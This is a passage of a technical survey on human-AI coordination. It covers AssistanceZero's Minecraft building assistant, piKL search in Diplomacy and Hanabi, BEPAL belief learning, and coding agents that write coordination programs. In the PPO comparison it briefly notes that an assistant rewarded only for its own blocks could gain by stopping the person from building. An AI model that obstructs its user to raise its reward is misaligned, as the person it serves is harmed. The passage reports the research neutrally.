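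There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so a computer that handled a billion billion of them a second would need about 10³⁸² seconds for one exact belief update. Inverse planning would also need a Q-function for each house. Random sampling doesn't help much, because a few thousand houses drawn at random would almost certainly miss the right one.

AssistanceZero replaces the list of houses with a network. The network takes the history of the game so far as input, and its output includes 11,000 probabilities, one for each block type at each location. These probabilities don't show how the blocks at different locations are related. If a roof is equally likely to be all oak or all stone, the network can only give each location a 50% chance of oak and a 50% chance of stone. This does little harm here because the reward counts each block separately. Once the person places an oak block, the network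 can predict oak for the rest of the roof because it was trained on many roofs.

### One step of the search

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go through self-play by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero can calculate the result of any move, but the assistant can't, because the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on the person's hidden plan for the house. AssistanceZero's network therefore predicts the person's next action and the planned house, in addition to rating the assistant's own actions and the current situation.

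Each simulation in the search has five steps:

1. Choose the assistant's action a that has the highest score after history h.
2. Draw an action for the person from the network's prediction.
3. Apply both actions using the known rules of the game, and add them to the history.
4. Estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted house.
5. Repeat until the search reaches a history it hasn't visited, use the network to estimate the value from there, and update the average value of every action on the path.

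The score in the first step is

Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √(Σ_b N(h, b)) / (1 + N(h, a))

Q is the average value found for the action so far, rescaled to between 0 and 1. N counts how often the search has tried an action, the sum runs over all the assistant's actions b, π is the network's initial preference, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose the search has tried a wall block five times, a roof block three times and waiting once. Their average values are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and the network's preferences are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. With c = 1, the scores are 0.8, 0.65 and 0.9, so the search tries waiting next, even though waiting has the lowest average value. If that value stays at 0.3, the score for waiting drops to about 0.72, and the search returns to the wall block.

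Suppose the network gives an 80% chance that the plan has this wall block and a 20% chance that the location should be empty. The expected reward for placing the block is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Waiting earns no immediate reward, but the person's next action may show how high the wall should be. The search can take this into account because each simulated history leads to a new belief. Q_MDP, the shortcut used in CLIPS, leaves out the benefit of this information.

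In training, the network learns to predict the real house, which is known in the simulation. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, and this loss is lowest when the probabilities are accurate. But in Yuan and colleagues' referential game, the listener learned its belief only from reward, which pushed it towards false certainty. The assistant's network also needs its memory of earlier steps. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed that memory, the share of the house that the assistant built fell from about 25% to zero.

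### Comparison with learning from reward alone

The main comparison was with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from reward without planning. Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant on 1,000 games with unseen houses and a simulated person who copied human moves. Each PPO row in the table adds a change to the row above it.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
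|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| Rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| Extra training signal for correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search when acting | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

PPO easily learns to build a house when it knows the plan, but without the plan it learns to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses lose points and the shared reward also varies with what the person does. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helps a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the assistant could then gain by stopping the person from building.

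The last row shows that AssistanceZero needs search during training but not when acting, because by the end of training the policy network has learned to reproduce the search's results.

### Choosing a simulated person

At one step a second, 8 million steps would take about 95 days of continuous building, so a model has to replace the person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 sessions, half of which included an experienced player as assistant. The researchers had given each person a plan, so they knew the reward behind every action and didn't have to infer people's goals and biases at the same time.

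The researchers compared eight simulated people. Two learned to build from reward alone, three imitated people's recorded actions, and three combined imitation with planning. The table shows results for four of them, each building alone. A lower prediction error means a closer match to people's recorded actions.

| Simulated person | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
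| Trained for reward with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Trained for reward with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Copy of human moves | 1.89 | 41% |
| Copy combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The agents trained for reward are too efficient to resemble people. The model trained to imitate people predicts single moves best, but its small errors accumulate, so it builds too slowly. Adding planning to this model brings its speed close to that of real people with little loss of accuracy. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of eight simulated people and tested it with all eight. The imitation models with planning produced the best assistants overall, and the agents trained for reward produced the worst.

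The chosen model plans as if the assistant will do nothing. The literal robot in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block task expects a person who plans the same way. An assistant trained with such a model has little incentive to learn that a person might place a block to teach it something.

### Results with imitation and with people

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained two assistants by imitation. The first learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated games with the plans removed. The second started from that network and learned to copy the experienced assistant in the recordings. The simulated person needed 245 building actions without help, 240 and 241 with the two imitation assistants, and 179 with AssistanceZero. The imitation assistants built 2.3% and 2.9% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26%. The second imitation assistant had only nine sessions to copy, so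 its results are weak evidence about how well imitation would do with plenty of data.

Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the second imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. The order varied between participants, and they weren't told which assistant they had. They rated the helpfulness of the imitation assistant at 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05).

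Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Nobody had programmed this response. It results from the assistant updating its belief after each action.

The study is good evidence that a partner model based on five people can be enough to help strangers. But the task rewards every correct block immediately, and a person who dislikes what the assistant built can break it. A fixed partner model may do more harm where mistakes are harder to see or reverse.

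### Search held close to human play

The combination of copying and planning comes from piKL, which Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed for games. They start with an anchor policy τ, a network trained to copy human moves, and look for the policy π that maximizes

u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

Here u is the expected reward, and the KL divergence measures how far π departs from human play. The weight λ sets the price of departing. For a single decision in which action a is worth Q(a), the best policy is

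π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

This is Boltzmann rationality with β = 1/λ, except that it also multiplies each action's probability by how often people choose that action. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, and B is worth 1 point more. The agent plays B 11% of the time with λ = 10, 23% of the time with λ = 1, and almost always with λ = 0.1. If people chose B one time in a thousand, B would have to be worth about 6.9λ more than A for the agent to play them equally often. A large λ keeps the agent predictable, while a small one lets it pursue better moves that might confuse a partner.

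An agent can become more human-like without losing reward. In chess, adding search to a model that imitates human moves made it stronger and raised the share of moves it predicted correctly for players rated around 1900 from 53.2% to 54.3%. Jacob and colleagues suggest that strong players plan further ahead, which a model that only imitates their moves does poorly.

They also tested piKL in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory but need one another's support. The players couldn't send messages. With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as well as the copy and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored higher and predicted human moves better than search without a penalty.

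In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) kept the penalty throughout self-play. Without it, even an agent that began by imitating human moves drifted away from human play as training continued. Their agent, Diplodocus, assumes that other players have a range of λ values but uses a low one itself, so it can choose better moves than the fairly ordinary ones it expects from them.

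Sixty-two people took part in a tournament of 200 games. Each game had six people and one agent, so an equal share of the points would be 14.3%.

| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, higher λ in training | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus, lower λ in training | 26% | 3 |
| Best response to a copy of human play | 23% | 6 |
| Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

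Each average has a standard error of 3 or 4 points, so the tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus is better than the best response to a copy. Its advantage over ordinary self-play is much clearer. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each picked a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

### The same penalty in Hanabi

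In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the penalty at three stages to build a Hanabi agent called piKL3:

1. They trained a copy of human play on about 235,000 games, used search with several values of λ to generate games at different skill levels, and trained a new human model on those.
2. They trained a best response to this model with Q-learning, choosing each next action a by the highest Q(a) + λ · log τ(a).
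3. During play, they ran another search that stayed close to the best response and mainly served to prevent serious mistakes.

The searches sample possible hands from a learned belief network, which predicts the player's own cards one at a time. The assumed partner is based on human data rather than on random play, as in off-belief learning, so the agent can use human conventions.

In the first test, 56 people of varying skill each played one game with piKL3, one with an ordinary best response to a model that imitates human play, and one with a human expert they didn't know. They averaged 17.18, 16.73 and 14.54 points, respectively. The two agents' scores were too close to show which was the better partner. The 14 participants who were experts scored highest with a human expert, averaging 23.14 against 19.29 with piKL3, probably because the experts already shared conventions.

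In the second test, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and 21.21 with the ordinary best response (p = 0.097). They reached the full 25 points in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with the ordinary best response (p = 0.058). These results favour the penalty but are inconclusive. Hu and colleagues didn't have enough games to test the three stages separately.

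The penalty makes an agent less likely to invent a private code, but it keeps the agent close to the average habits of the people in the data. It does not adjust to a pair with its own conventions, and the agent remains unlikely to use a better convention that is rare among people. Hu and colleagues suggest fitting the penalty to each player over repeated games. They consider the method's main limitation to be the large number of human games it needs.

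### Training the belief on facts as well as reward

A human anchor needs human data, whereas an agent's belief can also improve through a more direct training signal. Huang, Khan and colleagues, in *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems*, presented such a method, BEPAL, in 2026. Each agent summarizes its observations and its partners' messages in a list of numbers, which also serves as its own message to the others. During training, a second network, the decoder, has to work out facts that the agent can't see from this list. The total loss is

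L = L_RL + λ · L_aux

L_RL is the usual loss from reward, and L_aux is the squared difference between the predicted facts and the true ones. The designers choose the facts for each task, such as where the other agents are and who has the ball. After training, they remove the decoder, so the agents need no extra computation to act.

Huang and colleagues compared BEPAL with TarMAC, in which agents broadcast to everyone, and MAGIC, in which messages pass along a network of connections. They built a version of BEPAL for each arrangement.

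| Task and measure | TarMAC | BEPAL, broadcast | MAGIC | BEPAL, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching moving prey, steps needed | 38.9 | 20.9 | 32.2 | 24.3 |
| Crossing busy junctions, success | 19% | 64% | 46% | 83% |
| Football with limited vision, success | 31% | 86% | 20% | 63% |
| Warehouse deliveries, reward | 0.04 | 14.11 | 12.29 | 13.27 |

In the warehouse, agents receive a reward only after a long sequence of correct actions, so they all started by copying a hand-written teacher. After the teacher was removed, TarMAC's performance collapsed, while both versions of BEPAL got worse at first and then outperformed the teacher. The extra target gives agents something to learn from when reward is rare, and encourages them to keep information about their teammates even when it doesn't lead to immediate reward.

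Agents with more accurate beliefs also tended to perform better, with a rank correlation of −0.94 between belief error and success in the football task. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because beliefs and play both normally improve during training. The comparison with TarMAC and MAGIC also doesn't separate the effect of the extra loss from the effects of other design differences.

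Adding a similar training target to PPO didn't help in the Minecraft task. When Laidlaw and colleagues also trained the best PPO assistant to predict the house, its share of the building fell from 7.2% to 2.8%. This may be because BEPAL's agents have a known goal and lack only facts about the world, whereas the Minecraft assistant also has to decide when its guess about the goal is good enough to act on. AssistanceZero makes that decision explicitly through search.

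BEPAL's partners are all machines that share one network, so Huang and colleagues don't show that its beliefs would suit a human partner. A simulator can also supply a teammate's true position as a training target, but no instrument can measure what a person wants or believes, so researchers would have to assign people goals, as in the Minecraft recordings, or ask them.

### Assistance games since AssistanceZero

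AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find a good policy, but the algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have a guarantee for repeated short games. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from 63% of the best pair's reward grows roughly no faster than T^(3/4). The bound on the average shortfall per round therefore shrinks like 1/T^(1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds, or only four times as many if the two players share a string of random numbers. The guarantee requires the person to follow a prescribed algorithm too, whereas participants in the Minecraft study could build as they liked.

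*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* also points out that solvers such as AssistanceZero can't handle goals expressed in ordinary language. Its assistant, REVOIR, keeps the designed comparison between asking a question and acting now, but uses language models to suggest what the user might want and to evaluate possible outcomes. In a household planning task with simulated users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences without training. A policy trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering task where users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR's comparison often favored answering first and waiting for the correction.

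## Language models that estimate beliefs or write the policy

Language models are trained on a lot of text about how people talk and act, so they can supply parts of a design that engineers would otherwise write or train for each task. A language model can estimate what the partner wants during a task and pass its estimates to an ordinary belief update, or it can write the whole policy as a program before the task starts.

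### Likelihoods from a language model

Inverse planning usually requires solving a planning problem for every possible goal. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) replaces those calculations with a language model. In the task, based on the game La Boca, a person and a robot arm stack nine coloured pieces in a space of 4 × 4 × 4 cells. Each has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and the structure has to match both.

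The robot starts by giving four possible pictures a probability of 1/4 each. It then updates this belief in three steps:

1. For each picture, the language model predicts what a person with that picture would plausibly do.
2. The model compares these predictions with what the person has done so far and rates how well they fit.
3. The ratings serve as the likelihoods in Bayes' rule.

The belief goes to a planner, also a language model, which chooses a subgoal and then a move. A hand-written program checks that the piece fits and has support beneath it. If the move fails the check, the program returns the reason and the planner tries again.

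The second step may count earlier moves twice, because it multiplies a rating of the person's whole history into a belief that already reflects those moves. Suppose the first moves favour one of two hypotheses by 3 to 1, and later moves fit both equally well. The belief in the favoured hypothesis should stay at 0.75, but counting the first moves again raises it to 0.9.

This matters little in such a short task. The belief module ran every second trial, and participants finished in 5.2 trials on average, so the belief changed just twice per task. On average, the probability of the correct picture rose both times.

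Five graduate students each worked with three robots in random order. One robot used the full system, another used the same system without the belief module, and the third used a policy learned through self-play.

| Robot | Average steps | Participants who finished | Trust score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with belief module | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
| Language model without it | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
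| Reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

The average trust score beforehand was 68.6. Four participants gave up on the reinforcement learning robot after 8 to 14 steps because its behaviour frustrated them, so its average mostly describes unfinished attempts. That robot's policy also ignored speech, while the other two robots could discuss the plan. The effect of the belief module is the 1.2-step difference between the first two rows, which is weak evidence of a benefit among five people.

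In simulation, two reinforcement learning policies that had trained together finished all ten games, in five steps on average. When one of them played with the language model planner, the pair finished none.

### Letting the model choose the hypotheses

Mangalindan and colleagues still had to list the four pictures and decide that the hidden variable was a goal. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, gave these decisions to the language model as well. Their system answers questions about what characters in short scenarios believe or want. The language model proposes which mental variables matter, suggests a few values for each and estimates the probabilities that link them. The system then scores the resulting model M of the character's mind:

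U = −H(P(q | X)) − α · |M|

H is the uncertainty about the answer q given the observations X, |M| is the number of mental variables, and α is the penalty for each one. If the score is too low, the system adds a variable or looks at an earlier moment in the story.

In one example, a florist, Kavya, sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in an anniversary bouquet. The first model leaves out her actions and goals, and gives a probability of 0.5 that she believes the roses are fresh. Its score is −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693, so the system adds her actions and goals to the model. This helps because a florist would be unlikely to put roses she knew were damaged into an anniversary bouquet.

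The score rewards certainty, whether or not the answer is right. A model that gives probability 0.99 to a wrong answer has an uncertainty of 0.06, while an equally simple one that gives 0.8 to the right answer has an uncertainty of 0.50, so the system would choose the first.

AutoToM answered 80.9% of questions correctly across five benchmarks, compared with 82.7% when people specified the variables. GPT-4o, the language model inside AutoToM, answered 63.4% correctly by itself. Automating the design therefore lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on these questions. Working with a live partner is harder, partly because the system must query the language model several times for each inference. Zhang and colleagues also report that the language model's likelihoods can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar, as they would be for a robot deciding between two kinds of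 soup.

Designers can also train the language model to make better updates itself. In "Bayesian teaching", which Linlu Qiu and colleagues published in 2026, a language model learns to imitate the predictions of an exact Bayesian model. Yuan and colleagues' pretraining in the referential game used the same idea on a small scale. The exact model needs a prior and a likelihood, so the trained weights reflect its designers' assumptions about people.

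### Using the belief to decide what to say

An accurate belief helps a partner only if the machine acts on it. An early system that kept the two steps separate was GOMA, which Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, built for household tasks where each partner sees only part of the home. A language model helps infer the person's goal from their actions and messages, and an explicit planner predicts what they will do next. The value of telling the person a fact is

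KL(their plan after hearing it ‖ their plan now) − C

where C is the cost of speaking. Suppose a person needs a plate and is equally likely to look in any of four places. Telling them that the plates are on the coffee table changes the probability of going there from 1/4 to 1, which is worth log 4, or 1.39, before the cost. If they were already 90% likely to go there, the message would be worth only 0.11. A fact that has nothing to do with their goal leaves the plan unchanged and is worth nothing, so the assistant stays silent.

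Twelve people each tried five set-ups in a simulated home, including one in which they worked alone. GOMA sped them up the most and received the best ratings. Another assistant, CoELA, inferred goals in the same way but let a language model decide what to say. CoELA mostly reported progress on its own subgoal, and participants thought it did not understand what they wanted.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer language models on similar problems, in which teams of simulated agents had private information and could send only limited messages. On the harder half of the tasks, none of the seven models solved any task in all three attempts, although they correctly answered 45% of direct questions about what a teammate knew. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can report beliefs they fail to use.

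The gap is less uniform than that comparison makes it look. The harder tasks came from a process that deliberately built on earlier failures. On the standard tasks, two Gemini models completed about 40% of attempts and answered only 27.5% of the belief questions correctly. Reporting a belief and acting on it seem to be separate skills, which is a reason to test a belief estimator together with the planner that uses it.

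### Programs written in a single pass

When a language model writes the policy in advance, a single program specifies both how to form beliefs and how to act on them. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested such programs on nine small games, along with language models that chose each move directly. Most of the models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, were from an older generation.

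In one game, the first player sees a cat or a dog and the second has to name it. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the second player sees the animal. A pair that shares a code for the light earns 10. Two strangers who each pick a code at random average 0 if they rely on the light, while removing the wall guarantees 5.

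The language models often used the light anyway. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro switched it on for a cat, and GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean a dog. In its reasoning, each model described its own code as the usual one. When the prompt stated that the partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of games, down from 75%. In the rest, it turned the light on regardless of the animal, so the light gave the partner no information.

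The programs used similar codes. Many put the animals and the signals in order and matched them up, but the order varied between programs. Some put "on" before "off", which pairs "cat" with "on". Others treated off as 0 and on as 1, which pairs "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order is no safer because it depends on the language, and in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). Across the games, the programs scored well in self-play and much lower in cross-play.

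As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues added a short instruction to the prompt to avoid any signalling code that an equivalent one could replace and any division of roles that could be reversed. Other-Play enforces much the same principle by shuffling symmetries. When models chose each move directly, the instruction reduced failures in five of the nine games for GPT-5.2 and six for Grok 4.1 Fast. For the programs, it closed the gap between self-play and cross-play in only two games. It also made agents too cautious in games where they had time to form a convention.

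### Programs that the model tests and revises

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, got far better results with newer models and a different procedure. They used coding agents, which are language models connected to tools for editing files and running programs. Each run works as follows:

1. The agent reads the rules of the game, the rewards and what each player can see.
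2. It writes a program that chooses moves for both players.
3. It runs the program in self-play and receives the scores.
4. It records the reason for each change and the result, then revises the program.
5. Within two hours, it settles on the version it judges most likely to work with strangers.

The prompt includes a statement that partners will come from separate runs and a warning against private conventions, but the agent never meets those partners. The finished program then plays without help from the language model.

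The tests included two games in which earlier methods had done badly. In Overcooked V2, each cook sees only part of the kitchen and the recipe changes at random. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. Some layouts let one cook show the recipe by starting the dish, and others have a button that displays it but deducts 5 points. In the "test-time" layouts, the cooks have to use the results of deliveries to work out what each other's signals mean. In Yokai, players look at hidden cards, group them by colour, leave hints and decide when to stop.

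The table gives average scores in three Overcooked V2 layouts and in Yokai with nine cards and perfect memory. All rows except the first show cross-play scores between separate runs of the same method.

| Method | Demonstration, wide | Button, simple | Test-time, simple | Yokai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play, own partner | 195 | 154 | 145 | 7.5 |
| Ordinary self-play, cross-play | 40 | −55 | −81 | 1.6 |
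| Best earlier method in each game | 62 | 46 | 7 | 4.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 211 | 137 | 155 | 7.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 203 | 134 | 172 | 7.0 |

In Yokai with sixteen cards, the earlier method scored 0 even with its own partner, while programs by both models scored 8.0 in cross-play. Programs written by different models also worked together better than separate runs of any earlier method had. In a nine-card version with imperfect memory, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 6.9 points, compared with 5.7 for pairs of people in 25 games. Those people did not play with the programs.

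### Why the results differ

Chirra and colleagues used newer models than Hayler and colleagues and a different procedure. To separate the two effects, they also had three models write programs in a single pass, as Hayler and colleagues had done. GPT-6 Astra's single-pass programs beat the strongest earlier learning method in nine of ten environments, so the newer model accounts for much of the improvement. Testing and revising improved cross-play in 25 of 30 comparisons with single-pass code. The first draft written with the editing tools, before any scores were available, beat single-pass code in only eight of the 30, so the tools did little without the scores.

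Self-play scores can also be a poor guide for a weaker model. In the simple test-time layout, revision raised the self-play score of GPT-5.6 Luna's programs from 26 to 54 but lowered their cross-play score from 26 to 8.

The instruction to prepare for unfamiliar partners also matters. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked for the highest self-play score and selected programs by that score, more capable models produced a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. The same ability that helps a program work with unfamiliar partners can also help it exploit conventions shared only with copies of itself.

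Chirra and colleagues did not repeat the cat and dog game, so their results don't show that newer models have solved it. In Hayler and colleagues' later tests, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Players in the cat and dog game get no second chance after a misunderstanding, but a game of Overcooked V2 lasts long enough for a program to notice one and change its signals.

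One program written by GPT-6 Astra keeps an explicit probability for each way the cook might read its markers. When the cook starts a dish, the program assigns a likelihood of 0.98 to readings that predicted the chosen ingredient and 0.02 to those that predicted the other ingredient. Before each update, it mixes its old belief with its starting belief, using weights of 0.85 and 0.15. This helps it follow a partner who changes their interpretation. The fixed-share rule in TALENTS serves the same purpose, but a person included that rule in the design.

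### Hanabi with written conventions

Human Hanabi players often agree on conventions before a game, which the strict definition of zero-shot coordination doesn't allow. Chirra and colleagues gave some coding agents the beginner's level of the H-group conventions, a published system that many players use. They tested the programs these agents wrote with two kinds of bot. The first kind learned from records of human games, like the human proxies described earlier. The second, Will-Hanabi, uses hand-written rules to follow the H-group conventions.

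| Policy | Cross-play, same method | With bots trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, conventions given | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network trained with Claude Fable 5.1's program | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

The written conventions help a great deal when the partner follows the same document, but slightly lower the score with bots that imitate recorded human play, perhaps because people don't strictly follow the beginner's rules.

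Written programs score lower than trained networks with partners of their own kind. Chirra and colleagues suggest that it is hard to write out beliefs that depend on a long history of hints. Their hybrid, in the last row, therefore trains a recurrent network through self-play and adds a penalty for departing from the program:

L = L_SP − λ · E[ log π(a_code | τ) ]

L_SP is the self-play loss, a_code is the move the program would make after history τ, and π is the network's probability of making that move. With λ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.14 if the network gives the program's move a probability of 0.5, and 0.92 if it gives it 0.01. The network can still depart from the program where doing so improves self-play enough to outweigh the penalty.

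The penalty in piKL also keeps an agent close to human play, but it requires a large collection of human games. Here a document describing the conventions replaces the games, though someone must already have written it. When enough games exist, learning from them may still work better. The best hybrid scored 21.75 with the bots trained on human games, while Dizdarević and colleagues' best response to a copy of human play scored 22.59 after training on the full data set. The comparison is rough, because off-belief learning also scored higher in Dizdarević and colleagues' tests than in the tests of the hybrid.

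The document can also convey moves that self-play rarely discovers, such as the finesse. In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's programs completed 32% of the available finesses with the conventions and none without them. An ordinary self-play agent also completed none.

### Who designed the program

A generated program is fixed before play and made for one task, like a designer's formulas, but a language model with learned weights, not a person, chose its hypotheses and its likelihood of 0.98. The model then revised the program using the scores from play. By the usual definitions, the program is neither hand-designed nor learned by fitting a network to the task.

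This greatly reduces the work of writing new functions for each task. Someone still has to describe the rules and supply a simulator, but the agent does the rest within two hours. Chirra and colleagues could run most of their experiments on subscriptions that cost about $200 a month each. So far, the best results require the most capable models.

When a language model writes the policy, some of the work shifts to checking the program. Programs by GPT-6 Astra averaged 182 lines and those by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 316, and many of the lines were dense array operations with unexplained constants. An engineer can find the line that makes a cook wait and change it, which is impossible with a network's weights. But the programs are much harder to follow than a table of literal updates, and Chirra and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to help interpret them. The hybrid network can't be edited this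 way, because its final policy is a set of weights.

The programs also draw on whatever the language model learned in training. Chirra and colleagues tested whether the models had memorized the benchmark by asking them about it. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six Overcooked V2 layouts. The Claude models named all six, but no model could redraw one exactly. A model that cannot name a layout may still have been trained on useful information about it. Results on two newly designed layouts are better evidence against memorization. On one of them, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 81 in self-play and 77 in cross-play, compared with 80 and 36 for ordinary self-play training.

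More general knowledge is harder to rule out, and it may help cooperation. One of GPT-6 Astra's programs assumes that a partner carrying a plate is about to serve, as most people would. However, language models trained on similar text may also share habits that people lack, which would raise scores when generated programs play together but wouldn't help a human partner. Only games with people could distinguish these habits from knowledge that people share, and all the partners in these tests were programs or bots.
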